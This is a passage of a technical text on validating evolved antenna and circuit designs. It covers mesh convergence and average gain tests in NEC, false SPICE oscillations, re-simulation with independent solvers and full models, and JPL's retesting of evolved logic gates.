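| 35 | 2.9 | 11.22 | 13.29 | 0.28 |

The front-to-back ratio settles at around 23 segments and then drifts back up. The drift starts when the segments are 4.5 radii long, close to the value expected from Burke's figure. These changes are too small to matter in practice, but the finest model still gives a worse answer than one with an intermediate number of segments.

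With thicker wires the settled region can vanish. In Cebik, in *Notes on Fat-Wire Dipole Convergence*|

The resonant length of the thickest dipole rose with every refinement in NEC-4, and Cebik expects that some such models will never converge. But the gain stayed between 2.12 and 2.14 dBi for all the dipoles. If the fitness function uses only gain, rejecting this antenna because its resonant length does not converge would be a false alarm.

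The limits on segment length can also be too close together to halve the segments twice. For the 0.9 mm wire radius and 1,600 MHz in the earlier example, segments must be between 7.2 and 18.7 mm long. Halving the longest twice gives 9.4 and then 4.7 mm, which is too short. The engineer can instead divide by 1.5 each time, giving 18.7, 12.5 and 8.3 mm, and use r = 1.5 in the formula for p. The results will differ less, though, so small irregularities will affect the estimate more.

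A model can also converge to a wrong answer, as NEC-2 does where a thick wire joins a thin one. Refinement does not reduce model error either. A supergain antenna simulated in lossless metal will converge to a false gain, because that gain is correct for lossless metal and real metal has losses. Flisgen (2026), in *Electromagnetic Simulations*, recommends refining the mesh in every case, and also checking results against physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

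### The average gain test

The average gain test applies that law to antennas. In a lossless model, all the power that enters the antenna must leave it as radio waves. NEC calculates the input power from the voltage and current at the feed point, and the radiated power by adding up the radiation in all directions. In free space,

average gain = radiated power / input power

and the result should be 1.0. Over perfectly conducting ground it should be 2.0, because the same power goes into only half the directions.

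Cebik, in *The Average Gain Test*, suggests that a free-space value between 0.95 and 1.05 indicates a probably very accurate model, while one below 0.80 or above 1.20 calls for a better model. To convert a departure into decibels, the engineer calculates

correction = 10 log₁₀(average gain)

and subtracts it from the reported gain. Over perfect ground, the engineer first divides the average gain by 2. A value of 1.05 means that the gain is about 0.21 dB too high, and a value of 1.20 means about 0.79 dB.

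This works because the error is usually at the feed point. Burke explains that errors in the current barely change the total radiated power but do change the computed input resistance. If NEC makes the resistance too low, it also makes the input power too low, and the gain appears too high by the same factor in every direction. The engineer can therefore also correct the resistance by multiplying it by the average gain.

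Cebik tested a 14 MHz dipole with a second, unconnected wire beside it. When the wires were 12 inches apart, the gain was 2.2 dBi and the average gain was 1.0003. At 2 inches, the gain rose to 3.3 dBi and the average gain to 1.2942. Correcting for the average gain subtracts 1.12 dB, which brings the gain back to about 2.2 dBi. Cebik positioned these wires by hand, but an evolutionary search that rewarded uncorrected gain would probably push them together for the extra decibel.

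Mladenov's *Nec optimization scripts* describes nec.opt, a program that searches by differential evolution, which creates new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones. The program applies the correction to the gains before scoring them, apparently unless the user turns this off. The user can also include the size of the correction in the fitness function, so that the search avoids designs that need a large one.

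A printout in Mladenov, *nec.opt tutorial* shows the correction for the unoptimized starting model of a television antenna. The average gain is printed as 1.03 at every frequency, for which the formula gives 0.128 dB. The printed corrections range from 0.112 to 0.146 dB because the unrounded average gains range from about 1.026 to 1.034. At 470 MHz the program reports a gain of 9.674 dBi, so NEC's uncorrected figure was apparently 9.82 dBi. An error of this size would rarely change which antenna ranks first.

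Mladenov also lets the user adjust the radius of the wire at the feed point until the average gain reaches 1.0. This may well improve the model where the error arises, but once the engineer has tuned the model to pass the test, passing is no longer independent evidence that the model is right.

The correction can be wrong. Cebik simulated a Yagi with rods that narrowed in steps, and NEC-2 gave about 6.2 dBi with an average gain of 1.25. Subtracting the correction leaves 5.2 dBi, but a more reliable model with equivalent uniform rods gave 5.8. For a folded dipole made of one thick and one thin wire, the average gain was 0.75. The correction raises the gain from 0.97 to a believable 2.2 dBi, but it lowers the resistance from just under 400 ohms to under 300, when the right value is about 530. In both cases, an average gain far from 1.0 was a good warning of an error but not a dependable way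 to correct it. The folded dipole also shows that a simulator can understate the gain of a good design, which a search would then discard.

Other bad models pass the average gain test. A square loop with thick horizontal and thin vertical wires had an average gain of 0.9915, yet its impedance varied widely with the number of segments. A folded X-beam antenna scored 0.9641 but did not converge at any segment density that Cebik tried. Cebik therefore calls both the average gain test and the convergence test necessary but not sufficient. Together they catch most models with faulty geometry, but a few may pass both and still be wrong.

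Supergain in lossless metal is one error that can pass both checks, because the power balances perfectly when none is lost as heat. Once the engineer adds copper loss to the model, the average gain drops to the fraction of input power that the antenna radiates.

### False oscillations in SPICE

In a circuit simulator, the time step plays the part of the segment length. SPICE adjusts the step as it runs, but the rule that it uses to get from one step to the next can create behaviour of its own. With the trapezoidal rule, the default in the SPICE 2G6 program described earlier, the voltage v across an inductor L follows

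(v_old + v_new) / 2 = L × (i_new − i_old) / h

where i is the current and h the time step. Suppose a 1 millihenry inductor carries a steady 1 milliampere, so its voltage is zero, and an ideal switch cuts off the current within one step of 1 microsecond. The right side equals −1 volt, so the new voltage is −2 volts. After that the current stays at zero, and the equation becomes

v_new = −v_old

The voltage therefore jumps between +2 and −2 volts for as long as the simulation runs at that time step. A real inductor would produce one brief spike. A fitness function that rewarded oscillation would score this circuit as a 500 kHz oscillator. SPICE's automatic step control may not detect the problem, because it estimates the inductor's error from the current, which is correct.

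Engineers can recognize such an oscillation by its period, which is exactly two time steps. If they limit the step to half a microsecond and the switch still opens within one step, the false oscillation moves to 1 MHz, while a real one would stay at nearly the same frequency. Tightening the relative error tolerance, normally 0.001, also makes SPICE take smaller steps where it detects an error, but setting the maximum step is safer when the error estimate may miss the problem.

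Another check is to change the integration rule. Backward Euler, a simpler rule, uses only the new voltage:

v_new = L × (i_new − i_old) / h

Backward Euler gives −1 volt during the switching step and zero afterwards, so the ringing disappears. SPICE 2G6 offers the Gear methods, which include backward Euler, as its alternative to the trapezoidal rule.

Backward Euler has the opposite fault, because it damps real oscillations. In an ideal circuit of one inductor and one capacitor, an oscillation should keep the same amplitude forever. Backward Euler removes about 61% of the amplitude in each cycle with 20 steps per cycle, and about 39% with 40. An amplifier that would oscillate could therefore look stable. The trapezoidal rule keeps the amplitude exactly and, with 20 steps per cycle, makes the frequency only about 0.8% too low. When the two rules disagree, the engineer should reduce the time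 step until they agree, instead of assuming that the result with less oscillation is right.

These checks don't detect failures under conditions that the simulation leaves out. For example, smaller time steps alone would not have exposed an evolved NAND gate that failed at slow timescales.

### Creatures that exploited the time step

The clearest documented exploits of coarse time steps come from simulated creatures. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimmers in a simulator that advanced motion with a simple Euler method. This method was accurate enough for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors supplied free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

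A simplified calculation shows why fast twitching would be an advantage. The forward Euler method, which computes each new state entirely from the old one, makes an undamped oscillation grow. The amplitude grows by about 10% per cycle with 200 steps per cycle, and by a factor of about 2.6 with 20 steps. With the same time step, a movement ten times faster therefore gains far more amplitude in each cycle, and selection for speed will favour it.

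The other case involves soft robots that Cheney and colleagues evolved from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells, with larger steps for smaller bodies. The population evolved towards bodies of only a few cells. During the long steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. These pushes gave the robots free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

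The soft robots are especially relevant to engineering simulators because each robot's design affected how accurately the program simulated it. SPICE also sets its time steps according to the circuit's behaviour, and nec.opt sets the number of segments according to each wire's length. This saves time, but a search can find designs for which the automatic setting is poor. Engineers should set the resolution themselves for the final candidates.

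There seems to be no equally clear published case of an evolved antenna or circuit that gained its score from a coarse mesh or time step. Linden's tangled tree antennas come close, but Linden inferred the problem from their shape and did not trace it to the mesh. *Towards Manufacturing-Friendly Shapes in Discrete Topology Optimization* (2025) describes a computer-optimized antenna whose prototype did not match the simulation, and attributes the difference partly to the finite precision of numerical modelling and partly to the feed. Such optimized shapes can contain metal pieces that touch at a single point, or slots with no width, which are easy to represent in a mesh but impossible to manufacture as drawn.

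Such failures may be more common than published accounts show. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually fix the bug and move on, and most of these stories circulate only by word of mouth. A false antenna gain is also harder to notice than a robot that skids across the floor without legs, because an extra 2 dB looks like the result of a good design until someone refines the mesh or measures the antenna.

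## Re-simulating with an independent solver or a fuller model

Refining a mesh doesn't change the simulator's equations or the engineer's description of the design, so to find an error in either, the engineer has to simulate the design again with a more complete model or a different program.

The search for Linden's antenna treated the metal sheet beneath it as infinite. When Linden simulated the sheet at its real size, the peaks and dips in gain appeared at about the same angles as in the measurement, though they were somewhat larger. This fuller model was too slow for the search, but an engineer can run it once, on the winning design. It corrected only the sheet's size, and still used NEC's equations and treated the sheet as a perfect conductor.

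### What makes a second solver independent

Two solvers are independent to the extent that their errors are unrelated. They can differ in the equations they solve, how they divide the structure into pieces, and how they represent materials and the feed (where the signal enters). Most antenna simulators use one of three methods.

| Method | What it computes | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moment method (NEC) | Currents on the metal | Thin-wire formulas used outside their range; unsuitable segments |
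| Finite elements (HFSS) | Fields throughout a volume, usually divided into tetrahedra | Too few elements around thin wires and sharp edges; reflections from the edge of the volume |
| Finite-difference time-domain (FDTD) | Fields on a grid of boxes, advanced in small time steps | Slanted metal turned into stairs; waves that travel slightly too slowly; reflections from the edge of the grid |

Finite-element and FDTD programs can share an error that NEC does not have. Their mesh must end somewhere, and if the boundary there absorbs outgoing waves imperfectly, it reflects some of them back towards the antenna. NEC needs no such boundary because its equations already describe waves that travel away to infinity. However, NEC and most finite-element programs calculate one frequency at a time, so both can miss a narrow resonance between the chosen frequencies.

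An FDTD program can cover a whole band in one run, but it also has trouble with narrow resonances. With 20 cells per wavelength and the largest stable time step, waves moving along the grid are about 0.3% too slow. This lowers the simulated frequency of a 1,600 MHz resonance by about 4 MHz, half the bandwidth of the narrowband antenna considered earlier. The field in such an antenna takes about 300 cycles to fall to 1% of its initial strength, and a simulation that stops much sooner will blur the resonance.

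Solvers that use different methods are not always independent. At 1,600 MHz, a grid with 20 cells per wavelength has cells 9.4 mm wide, about five times the thickness of Linden's wire. FDTD programs therefore often use a special formula for thin wires, which introduces an approximation much like NEC's.

Two SPICE circuit simulators from different companies usually solve the same equations and may read the same file of transistor parameters. If the file is wrong, both will produce the same wrong voltages. Using a different transistor model or running a field simulation of the finished layout is a more independent check. The field simulation includes the coupling between connections that a component list leaves out.

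### How much agreement is worth

The earlier model of selection, in which an observed score is the sum of true quality and error, extends easily to two solvers:

S₁ = Q + E₁

S₂ = Q + E₂

Let r be the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The search selects a winner using S₁, and the engineer then re-simulates that winner with the second solver. If quality and both errors have the same variance, and the winner's first score is s, then

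expected S₂ = s × (1 + r) / 2

Half of the first solver's score is the design's true quality, which both solvers capture. The other half is error, and the second solver reproduces a fraction r of it.

In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, the winner had an observed score of about 5.45 and a true quality of about 2.7. With r = 0.8, the second solver will give a score of about 4.9 on average. An engineer would probably take this 10% drop as good confirmation, although the true quality is only half the original score.

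| Correlation r | Expected second score | Expected true quality if the second score is also 5.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 3.63 |
| 0.5 | 4.08 | 3.11 |
| 0.8 | 4.90 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The last column shows how much perfect agreement should raise the engineer's estimate. Perfect agreement between unrelated solvers is strong evidence that the design is good, because they would be unlikely to agree if it were poor. With r = 0.8, perfect agreement raises the estimate by only about 0.15.

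Engineers can't calculate r, the correlation between the two solvers' errors, from the solvers' scores alone, because the scores can be close either when both solvers are accurate or when both make the same mistake. If r = 0.8 and each solver's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two solvers' scores for a randomly chosen design has a standard deviation of only 0.63. To tell the two cases apart, engineers need designs whose true performance is known from measurement or exact theory.

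A second solver can also improve the choice of design. If the program ranked all 10,000 candidates by the average of two solvers' scores, and the solvers' errors were uncorrelated, the winner's expected quality would rise from 2.72 to 3.14. If the errors had a correlation of r = 0.8, it would rise only to 2.79. Re-simulating only the 100 highest scorers would usually find the same winner with a hundredth of the extra computation, so it makes sense to keep a list of good designs instead of only the best one.

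A single correlation is a crude summary, though. In the earlier example, the simulator is exact for 999 designs in 1,000 and adds 10 points to the remaining one. A second solver would expose the false winner if it lacked this flaw, but confirm it if it had the same one. Comparing the two solvers on a few dozen ordinary designs would probably not show whether they share the flaw. The comparison needs to include strange designs like those the search produces.

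### NEC and HFSS on strange antennas

In *Research on simulation consistency between NEC and HFSS on strange antenna*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2013) compared NEC with HFSS, using HFSS as the reference. People who evolve antennas often use NEC because it is fast and freely available, but Zeng and colleagues considered it insufficiently tested on the odd shapes that evolution produces. They found NEC reliable for strange wire antennas but unreliable for surface antennas, such as patches, which are flat pieces of metal on a board.

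The second result is expected given NEC-2's equations. Its surface model suits closed bodies, such as an aircraft hull, better than thin plates, and NEC-2 cannot represent a finite slab of insulating board. A finer mesh would correct neither problem. A search for patch antennas should therefore use the second solver from the start, because scores from NEC would have little connection to the real antennas.

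The result for wires is more reassuring than the evidence Linden had. Linden listed eleven papers that compared NEC-2 with measurements, theory or other simulators, but they dealt with conventional structures such as loops, ship-borne antennas and power lines. Even if NEC is reliable on a set of strange wire antennas, it can still be wrong about the winner of a particular search. A search may simulate thousands of wire antennas, and selection favors any whose performance NEC overestimates.

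Re-simulating each winner is therefore worthwhile. *Evolutionary Design of a Wide Band Flat Wire Antenna* describes a wireless network antenna evolved in NEC-2. The fitness function rewarded its radiation pattern and a good match over a wide band. NEC-2 predicted a gain above 10 dB, and the HFSS results agreed very well with those from NEC-2. The two programs solve different equations on different meshes, so an error in NEC's thin-wire formula is unlikely to explain the score. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the material properties and feed are modeled correctly, because an engineer may enter them in the same idealized form in both programs.

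### A feed wire that the search exploited

The clearest published case of a second solver exposing an exploit comes from Rayno and Linden's 2019 paper *Robust Feed Modeling of the Asymmetric Planar Mesh Dipole-Type Antenna*, which compared WIPL-D and Axiem, two commercial programs that both use the method of moments. Both apply a voltage across a small gap, but WIPL-D places the gap in a wire and Axiem places it at the edge of a flat conductor.

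The antennas were for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags. A typical tag chip has an impedance of 16 − j148 ohms, where the second number is the reactance and the minus sign means the chip behaves like a capacitor. To transfer the most power, the antenna needs an impedance with the opposite reactance, 16 + j148 ohms, so it must be strongly inductive. The genetic algorithm easily achieved this by making the feed wire in WIPL-D very long and thin. When Rayno and Linden exported the design to Axiem, which has no feed wire, the results were hard to match.

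The wire's inductance was real. At 915 MHz, a common frequency for such tags, 148 ohms corresponds to about 26 nanohenries, roughly what the standard formula gives for a straight wire 25 mm long and 0.2 mm thick. Other simulators that could model the wire agreed reasonably well with WIPL-D, and Rayno and Linden describe the result as a working antenna, so strictly speaking the design did not work only in simulation. But engineers expect to replace an ideal feed with a real connection, and this antenna would have lost its match if anyone had replaced the wire. It would also have been harder to build.

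Rayno and Linden then tried several feed models in both programs, using a third simulator as a tie-breaker where necessary. In the final version, the wavelength fixes the length and diameter of the feed wire, so the search can no longer change them, and a flat strip replaces the rest of the wire. The dimensions were a compromise because WIPL-D is most accurate when a feed wire is more than 30 times as long as its radius, but a short wire of those proportions is too thin for Axiem to represent well.

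After the change, the two programs gave reasonably similar results for one antenna without a board and for another on three board materials. Rayno and Linden ran these comparisons with a 50-ohm feed, for which the original model had already worked well, so the results are weaker evidence about the RFID impedance that caused the trouble. However, the new model did produce another working tag antenna.

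This case also shows that whether two solvers are independent depends on the error in question. WIPL-D and Axiem solve similar equations and might share other errors, but they modeled the feed differently, and the search had exploited the feed. Even a finite-element program would probably have reproduced the score if its model had included the same long wire.

### Fast approximations checked by the full solver

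Some searches replace the solver itself with a surrogate, a fast formula or neural network fitted to earlier simulations. The surrogate adds an error of its own to the solver's:

surrogate score = Q + solver error + fitting error

Simulating the winner with the full solver removes the surrogate's fitting error but leaves the solver's own error. Suppose a design's surrogate score is the sum of its true quality, the solver error and the fitting error, and that these are independent standard normal variables. The best of 10,000 candidates would then have, on average, a surrogate score of about 6.7, a full-solver score of about 4.4 and a true quality of about 2.2. The check is valuable, but a design that passes it may still fail in hardware if the solver is wrong.

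In 1997, Linden used a simple surrogate, a regression fitted to the dimensions and scores of recent antennas, to predict which new designs were worth simulating. It predicted "phenomenal" scores for some antennas that then failed badly when simulated in NEC. Linden attributed this to extrapolation, since the regression had no data near those designs.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose lower scores are better, as in Linden's runs, and the true score is cos x. With data only near x = 0, a good quadratic fit is 1 − x²/2. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.875, close to the true 0.878. At x = 3 it gives −3.5, although the true score is −0.99 and no design can score below −1. A search that minimized this formula would move as far from the data as its limits allowed.

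Linden's program simulated every newcomer that the regression ranked among the parents, then ranked the population again with the simulated scores. Designs that the regression overrated therefore used up simulations but did not pass their dimensions on to later generations. With the best settings, the method needed about 3,000 NEC simulations instead of about 4,000 to reach similar scores. Linden suggested ignoring implausibly good predictions or measuring how far a new design lay from the data.

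Neural networks have the same weakness. *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) calls designs whose true error is far larger than the surrogate predicts "adversarial designs". If a surrogate predicts that a design meets its target exactly, the design actually misses by the amount of the surrogate's error, which can be large where training examples are scarce. In *HFORD* (2026), Song, Wang and colleagues design inductors and transformers for chips, and call the problem an "optimization illusion". They point out that it can occur even when the surrogate is accurate on held-out test designs, because those resemble the training data, while optimization pushes towards the edge of what is possible.

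Two recent projects at the Tyndall National Institute in Ireland show how large the difference can be. Both searched for antenna designs with a resonance at a chosen frequency, meaning that the antenna reflects little of the incoming power there. The usual standard for a good match is −10 dB, at which the antenna reflects a tenth of the power.

In *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas*, Claussen and Ho (2026) used a neural network to optimize four antennas made of small metal squares, then simulated them in CST, a commercial field simulator.

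| Target (GHz) | Predicted resonance (GHz) | Simulated resonance (GHz) | Difference in depth (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.5–27.5 | 27.76 | 27.00 | 5.5 |
| 22–23 | 22.70 | 22.70 | 0.44 |
| 27–28 | 27.38 | 27.40 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 24.95 | 25.12 | 1.4 |

All four designs met the −10 dB standard in their target bands. In the first case the network's prediction was off by 0.76 GHz, but the simulated resonance was closer to the middle of the target band than the predicted one, so a surrogate error does not always make a design look better than it is. The network's average error on ordinary test antennas was 0.72 GHz, and three of the four optimized designs had much smaller errors. Rather and colleagues think their method of choosing among many starting points favored designs that the network predicted well, but four designs are too few to establish this.

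The second project, reported in Claussen and Ho's *Multi-Label Classification with Constrained Search for Inverse Design* (2026), provides much better statistics. It used an antenna with 480 switches between metal squares. For each of 22 target frequencies between 1.2 and 5.8 GHz, a surrogate-guided search proposed ten switch settings, and CST simulated all 220. In 54 of them, CST found no resonance reaching −8 dB within 1 GHz of the target. Among the other 166, the median frequency error was 152 MHz, and 38% were within 100 MHz of the target.

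A quarter of the proposals therefore failed, but the method worked well when CST was used to pick the best of every ten, which cut the median error to 23 MHz. A search that used CST at every step reached 35 MHz after 200 simulations per target, although its resonances were much deeper. The 23 MHz figure may be slightly optimistic because the candidates were selected using CST's output, but with only ten per target this effect should be small. Every simulation also treated the switches as ideal copper, which is probably a larger source of error.

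An earlier version of that surrogate predicted the whole reflection curve with a mean error of only 1.2 dB but misplaced the resonance by 1.46 GHz on average, nearly a third of the band. Most of the curve is flat, so a network can get a low average error by fitting the flat part, even if it misses the narrow dips. Engineers who compare two full solvers should likewise compare the quantity that the fitness function rewards, not just the average distance between the two curves.

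Other learned models have done better. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Electromagnetic and Nanophotonic Design* (2025), a review, reports that a network for designing Yagi antennas stayed within 0.5 dB of full simulation. In *A Manifold-Based Framework for Coupling-Aware Surrogate Optimization of Antenna Arrays* (2026), full simulation of three optimized arrays agreed well with the predicted strength of their unwanted side beams, but less well with the predicted polarization (the orientation of the radiated field). In *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026), FDTD confirmed a surrogate's design for an optical beam splitter. The design delivered about 3% more total power than one optimized directly with FDTD, and the search took 9 seconds instead of 238.

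These results probably differ in large part because performance is more sensitive to design changes in some cases than in others. Changing one switch in the 480-switch antenna can move a resonance by hundreds of megahertz, while a Yagi's gain usually changes gradually with the lengths and spacings of its rods. The amount of training data near the final design also matters, so Song and colleagues take half their training examples from sparsely covered regions of performance. They also penalize designs to which their model assigns low probability, and run a full simulation at the end.

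A related approach keeps a real solver but gives it a coarse mesh. Koziel, Pietrenko-Dabrowska and Szczepanski explain in *Versatile unsupervised design of antennas using flexible parameterization and computational intelligence methods* that designers usually correct such a model with a small number of accurate simulations. If the coarse model gives 9 dB where the accurate one gives 8, the program can subtract 1 dB from the coarse results for similar designs. The correction becomes less trustworthy as the search moves away from those designs, so the program needs new accurate simulations. Circuit evolution can save computation in the same way, by using a simplified transistor model during the search and a full one afterwards.

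### What to conclude when solvers disagree

A disagreement does not show which solver is wrong, and both may be right if they simulated different objects. The engineer should first check that both programs use the same dimensions, materials, ground and feed. For Rayno and Linden's designs, the results disagreed because only one program included a long wire. The engineer should then run a convergence test in each program, because a coarse mesh in the second solver can make a good design look bad.

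How much a disagreement between solvers matters also depends on the antenna's bandwidth. If one solver puts a resonance at 1,600 MHz and the other at 1,608 MHz, their scores for a narrowband antenna at exactly 1,600 MHz may differ by several decibels, although the resonant frequencies differ by only 0.5%. This difference is serious for an antenna with a bandwidth of 8 MHz, which may miss its band, but it hardly matters for one with a bandwidth of 200 MHz, and rejecting that design would be a false alarm.

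If the disagreement remains, the engineer can simplify the model until the two programs agree. For example, replacing copper with a perfect conductor in both programs shows whether they treat losses differently. Removing the board or substituting a simpler feed tests whether those parts cause the disagreement. The engineer can also run both programs on a similar structure with a known answer. A third solver can help settle the disagreement, but a match between two of the three is weaker evidence if those two share methods. Two programs that use the same thin-wire formula could easily agree on a wrong answer when a finite-element program gives the correct one.

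Specialists differ on how much weight agreement between simulations deserves. The IEEE standard for validating electromagnetic simulations (2022) accepts comparison with another program, as well as with measurements or exact solutions. Interference Technology, a trade publication, also recommends comparing two techniques, provided both model the physics correctly. In a Sandia National Laboratories report, *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf call it "improper and dangerous" to use such comparisons for validation.

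The disagreement is partly about terminology. In Trucano and colleagues' field, verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that those equations describe reality. They accept that comparing programs may help with verification, though they would put better tests first. Separating verification from validation is useful for evolved designs. A second solver is good at finding errors that come from one program's formulas or mesh, as many suspected exploits do, but it cannot reveal a fact that the engineer left out of both models.

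For example, suppose an engineer enters a permittivity of 4.4 for a circuit board (permittivity determines how much the material slows the waves), but the real value is 4.2. If the fields lie mostly inside the board, the resonant frequency varies as one over the square root of the permittivity, so a patch antenna designed for 2,450 MHz will resonate near 2,508 MHz. NEC-2 cannot model the board, but moment-method programs that can, finite-element programs and FDTD programs would all predict about 2,450 MHz from the 4.4 value. Their agreement would make the engineer more confident in the wrong frequency. Measuring a sample of the board would provide the correct permittivity for all the models.

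## Retesting evolved logic gates under conditions the search never tried

An incomplete test, like a wrong permittivity, gives misleading results in every solver that uses it. If the fitness function never includes a case in which a circuit's output must fall, no simulator, however accurate, will show that the output falls too slowly.

The best-documented examples are the evolved logic gates in the 2004 study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Stoica and colleagues wanted to manufacture an evolved circuit as a custom chip, which they believed nobody had done before. They found that the standard tests for conventional gates were not enough for evolved ones. Some of their earlier gates had passed every test in the search but failed a new one, even though they used SPICE both times.

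### An output that never had to fall

The OR gate discussed earlier, whose output was slow to fall, first appeared in Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen's *Polymorphic Electronics* (2001). The table shows the gate's two inputs as a pair of digits, with 1 for a high voltage. Only 00 should give a low output.

| Test | Inputs, in order | Output rises | Output falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the search | 00, 10, 01, 11 | Once | Never |
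| Afterwards | 00, 10, 00, 01, 00, 11, 00 | 3 times | 3 times |

The output probably falls slowly because its connection to ground is weak. To lower its output, a gate must drain the charge stored there, which takes roughly the resistance of the path to ground multiplied by the capacitance at the output. With a capacitance of 1 picofarad, that is 10 nanoseconds for a 10-kilohm path and 10 microseconds for a 10-megaohm path. SPICE normally starts from a steady state, in which this gate's output was already low, so even a very weak path would have been good enough during the search.

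The new test has seven steps instead of four, so it takes about 75% more simulated time. It covers all six input changes that should change the output. It doesn't cover the other six, such as 01 to 10, which should leave the output high, so a gate whose output dipped briefly during one of them would still pass. Testing all twelve changes would take 13 steps.

Stoica and colleagues had already noticed in 2001 that another of their gates reached the right voltages but was slow. They remarked that evolution "will not volunteer" qualities that the engineer wants but does not specify.

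### A gate that could not drive a copy of itself

An evolved AND gate worked well when its output fed a fixed capacitor, but its steady output voltage degraded when it drove a second copy of the same gate.

The problem arose because evolution had connected the AND gate's inputs to transistor sources and drains, the terminals that carry the current a transistor switches. Whatever drove the inputs therefore had to supply current. Inputs connected only to the transistors' control terminals would have drawn almost no steady current, because in the kind of transistor used here those terminals (confusingly also called gates) are insulated. If a logic gate with an output resistance of 10 kilohms must supply 100 microamperes, its output voltage drops by 1 volt. A capacitor could not reveal this problem because it draws current only while its voltage is changing.

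Using a copy of the circuit as the load tests both whether the gate can drive others and whether others can drive it, but it doubles the number of transistors in the simulation. During the search, Stoica and colleagues therefore preferred a rule that inputs could connect only to transistors' control terminals. This shortened the evolution of gates that could drive one another by almost a factor of ten. They then used the copy test on the final design. The rule excludes some sound circuits, since engineers sometimes deliberately pass signals through a transistor from source to drain.

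### A gate that worked only at high speed

The third failure was a NAND gate, whose output should be low only when both inputs are high. It worked when its inputs changed every few microseconds but not when they changed over seconds. Stoica and colleagues had evolved several circuits like this, which worked only if the inputs switched before stored charge drained away.

Suppose part of a circuit has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and leaks 1 picoampere. Its voltage changes by 100 volts per second, or 1 millivolt in 10 microseconds and 1 volt in 10 milliseconds. A test lasting 10 microseconds therefore cannot distinguish this stored voltage from one that transistors actively maintain. But testing only slowly favours slow gates.

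Stoica and colleagues recommend simulating for long enough to expose lost charge, with steps short enough to measure the gate's speed. For a later design they simulated 1.5 seconds. With a fixed step of 1 microsecond, that would take 1.5 million steps, compared with 10 for a 10-microsecond test. SPICE can save time by lengthening its steps when little is changing. Calculating the steady state for each of the four input combinations takes less computation, but is only a partial check. It treats capacitors as open circuits, so stored charge cannot sustain the output, but it does not measure speed.

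Testing a gate over longer times than the search used can easily raise a false alarm. Engineers deliberately build some fast logic and most computer memory around stored charge, and refresh it before it leaks away. A gate that fails after a second is acceptable if its inputs will always change within a microsecond. The engineer has to decide what the circuit is for before deciding which timescales matter.

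### Simple models during the search, full models afterwards

The laboratory also saved time by simulating transistors with a simplified model, level 3, for a Hewlett-Packard (HP) manufacturing process. Stoica and colleagues re-simulated the winning circuits with the manufacturer's more detailed model, BSIM, including its versions for unusually slow and fast transistors.

The researchers also wanted circuits that would work when made in more than one factory, as a textbook NAND gate does, so they simulated their final design with the parameters of a second manufacturing process. Unlike switching to a second solver, this retest changes the transistors and keeps the equations. A circuit that works with only one set of parameters may depend on a real peculiarity of that process or on an error in its model, and either would make it risky to build.

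The last checks varied the supply voltage by 10% in each direction and the temperature from −20 to 200 °C. Heat especially affects circuits that store charge because, as a rule of thumb, leakage doubles with every 10 °C, so it rises about a thousandfold between 27 and 127 °C. At 127 °C, the voltage in the example above would fall by a volt in about 10 microseconds instead of 10 milliseconds.

Most of the circuits that had evolved under partial testing passed the supply and temperature checks, but the study doesn't say how many failed. The engineers saved these checks for the end, which greatly reduced the number of simulations. A typical run had 40 candidates and 400 generations, or 16,000 evaluations. Three transistor speeds, three supply voltages and three temperatures make 27 combinations, so testing every candidate under all of them would take 432,000 simulations. Testing only the winner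 adds 27 to the original 16,000. If the winner fails, the engineer can repeat the whole search, and on average this still takes fewer simulations than testing every candidate, unless fewer than about one winner in 27 passes.

Some searches still save time by using simple models and fixed operating conditions. Campilho-Gomes, Tavares and Goes did this for the first amplifier they evolved in *Analog Flat-Level Circuit Synthesis With Genetic Algorithms* (2024), using SPICE's simplest transistor model. They used a more detailed model for a second amplifier, then evaluated the result in Spectre, a commercial simulator, where it had a gain of 102 against a target of 100. This supports the gain under the conditions they simulated, but gives little evidence of how the amplifier would perform at other temperatures or supply voltages.

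### The gate that reached silicon

The laboratory manufactured one design, a six-transistor gate whose function depends on its supply voltage. NASA's record, *Multifunctional Logic Gate Controlled by Supply Voltage*, describes a gate that acts as a NAND gate at 3.3 volts and a NOR gate at 1.8 volts. (A NOR gate's output is high only when both inputs are low.) Between those voltages, it behaves like a mixture of the two and tolerates less electrical noise.

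During the search, Stoica and colleagues tested every input change that should change the output, allowed inputs only at control terminals, and used the 1.5-second simulation. Afterwards, they checked that the gate could drive a copy of itself and ran the tests with the full transistor model, the second process, and varied supply and temperature. The gate passed them all. It had evolved for 1-kilohertz signals but also worked at 1 megahertz with a lighter load.

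The chip was made in HP's 0.5-micrometre process. Its measured output matched the simulation well, first for one sequence of the four input combinations and then for all the required input changes. Stoica and colleagues describe this as the first validation in silicon of a custom circuit with an evolved topology.

One working chip proves that an evolved circuit can behave as predicted, but it gives very little information about how often this will happen. If only 5% of such designs worked, a first attempt would still succeed one time in 20, so a single success cannot rule out a rate that low with 95% confidence. It also does not show which checks were necessary, because the laboratory did not manufacture the gates that failed them for comparison.

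A slow logic gate is also an easy test of a simulator, because it has to produce only two distinguishable voltages, and an error of a tenth of a volt would usually make no difference. Stoica and colleagues found the simplified transistor model accurate enough for this purpose but expected it to fail for designs near the limits of performance, such as those running at very high frequencies. The supply and temperature results apparently come from simulation alone. Manufacturers rarely fit their transistor models to measurements at temperatures as high as 200 °C, so the result at that temperature probably involves some extrapolation.

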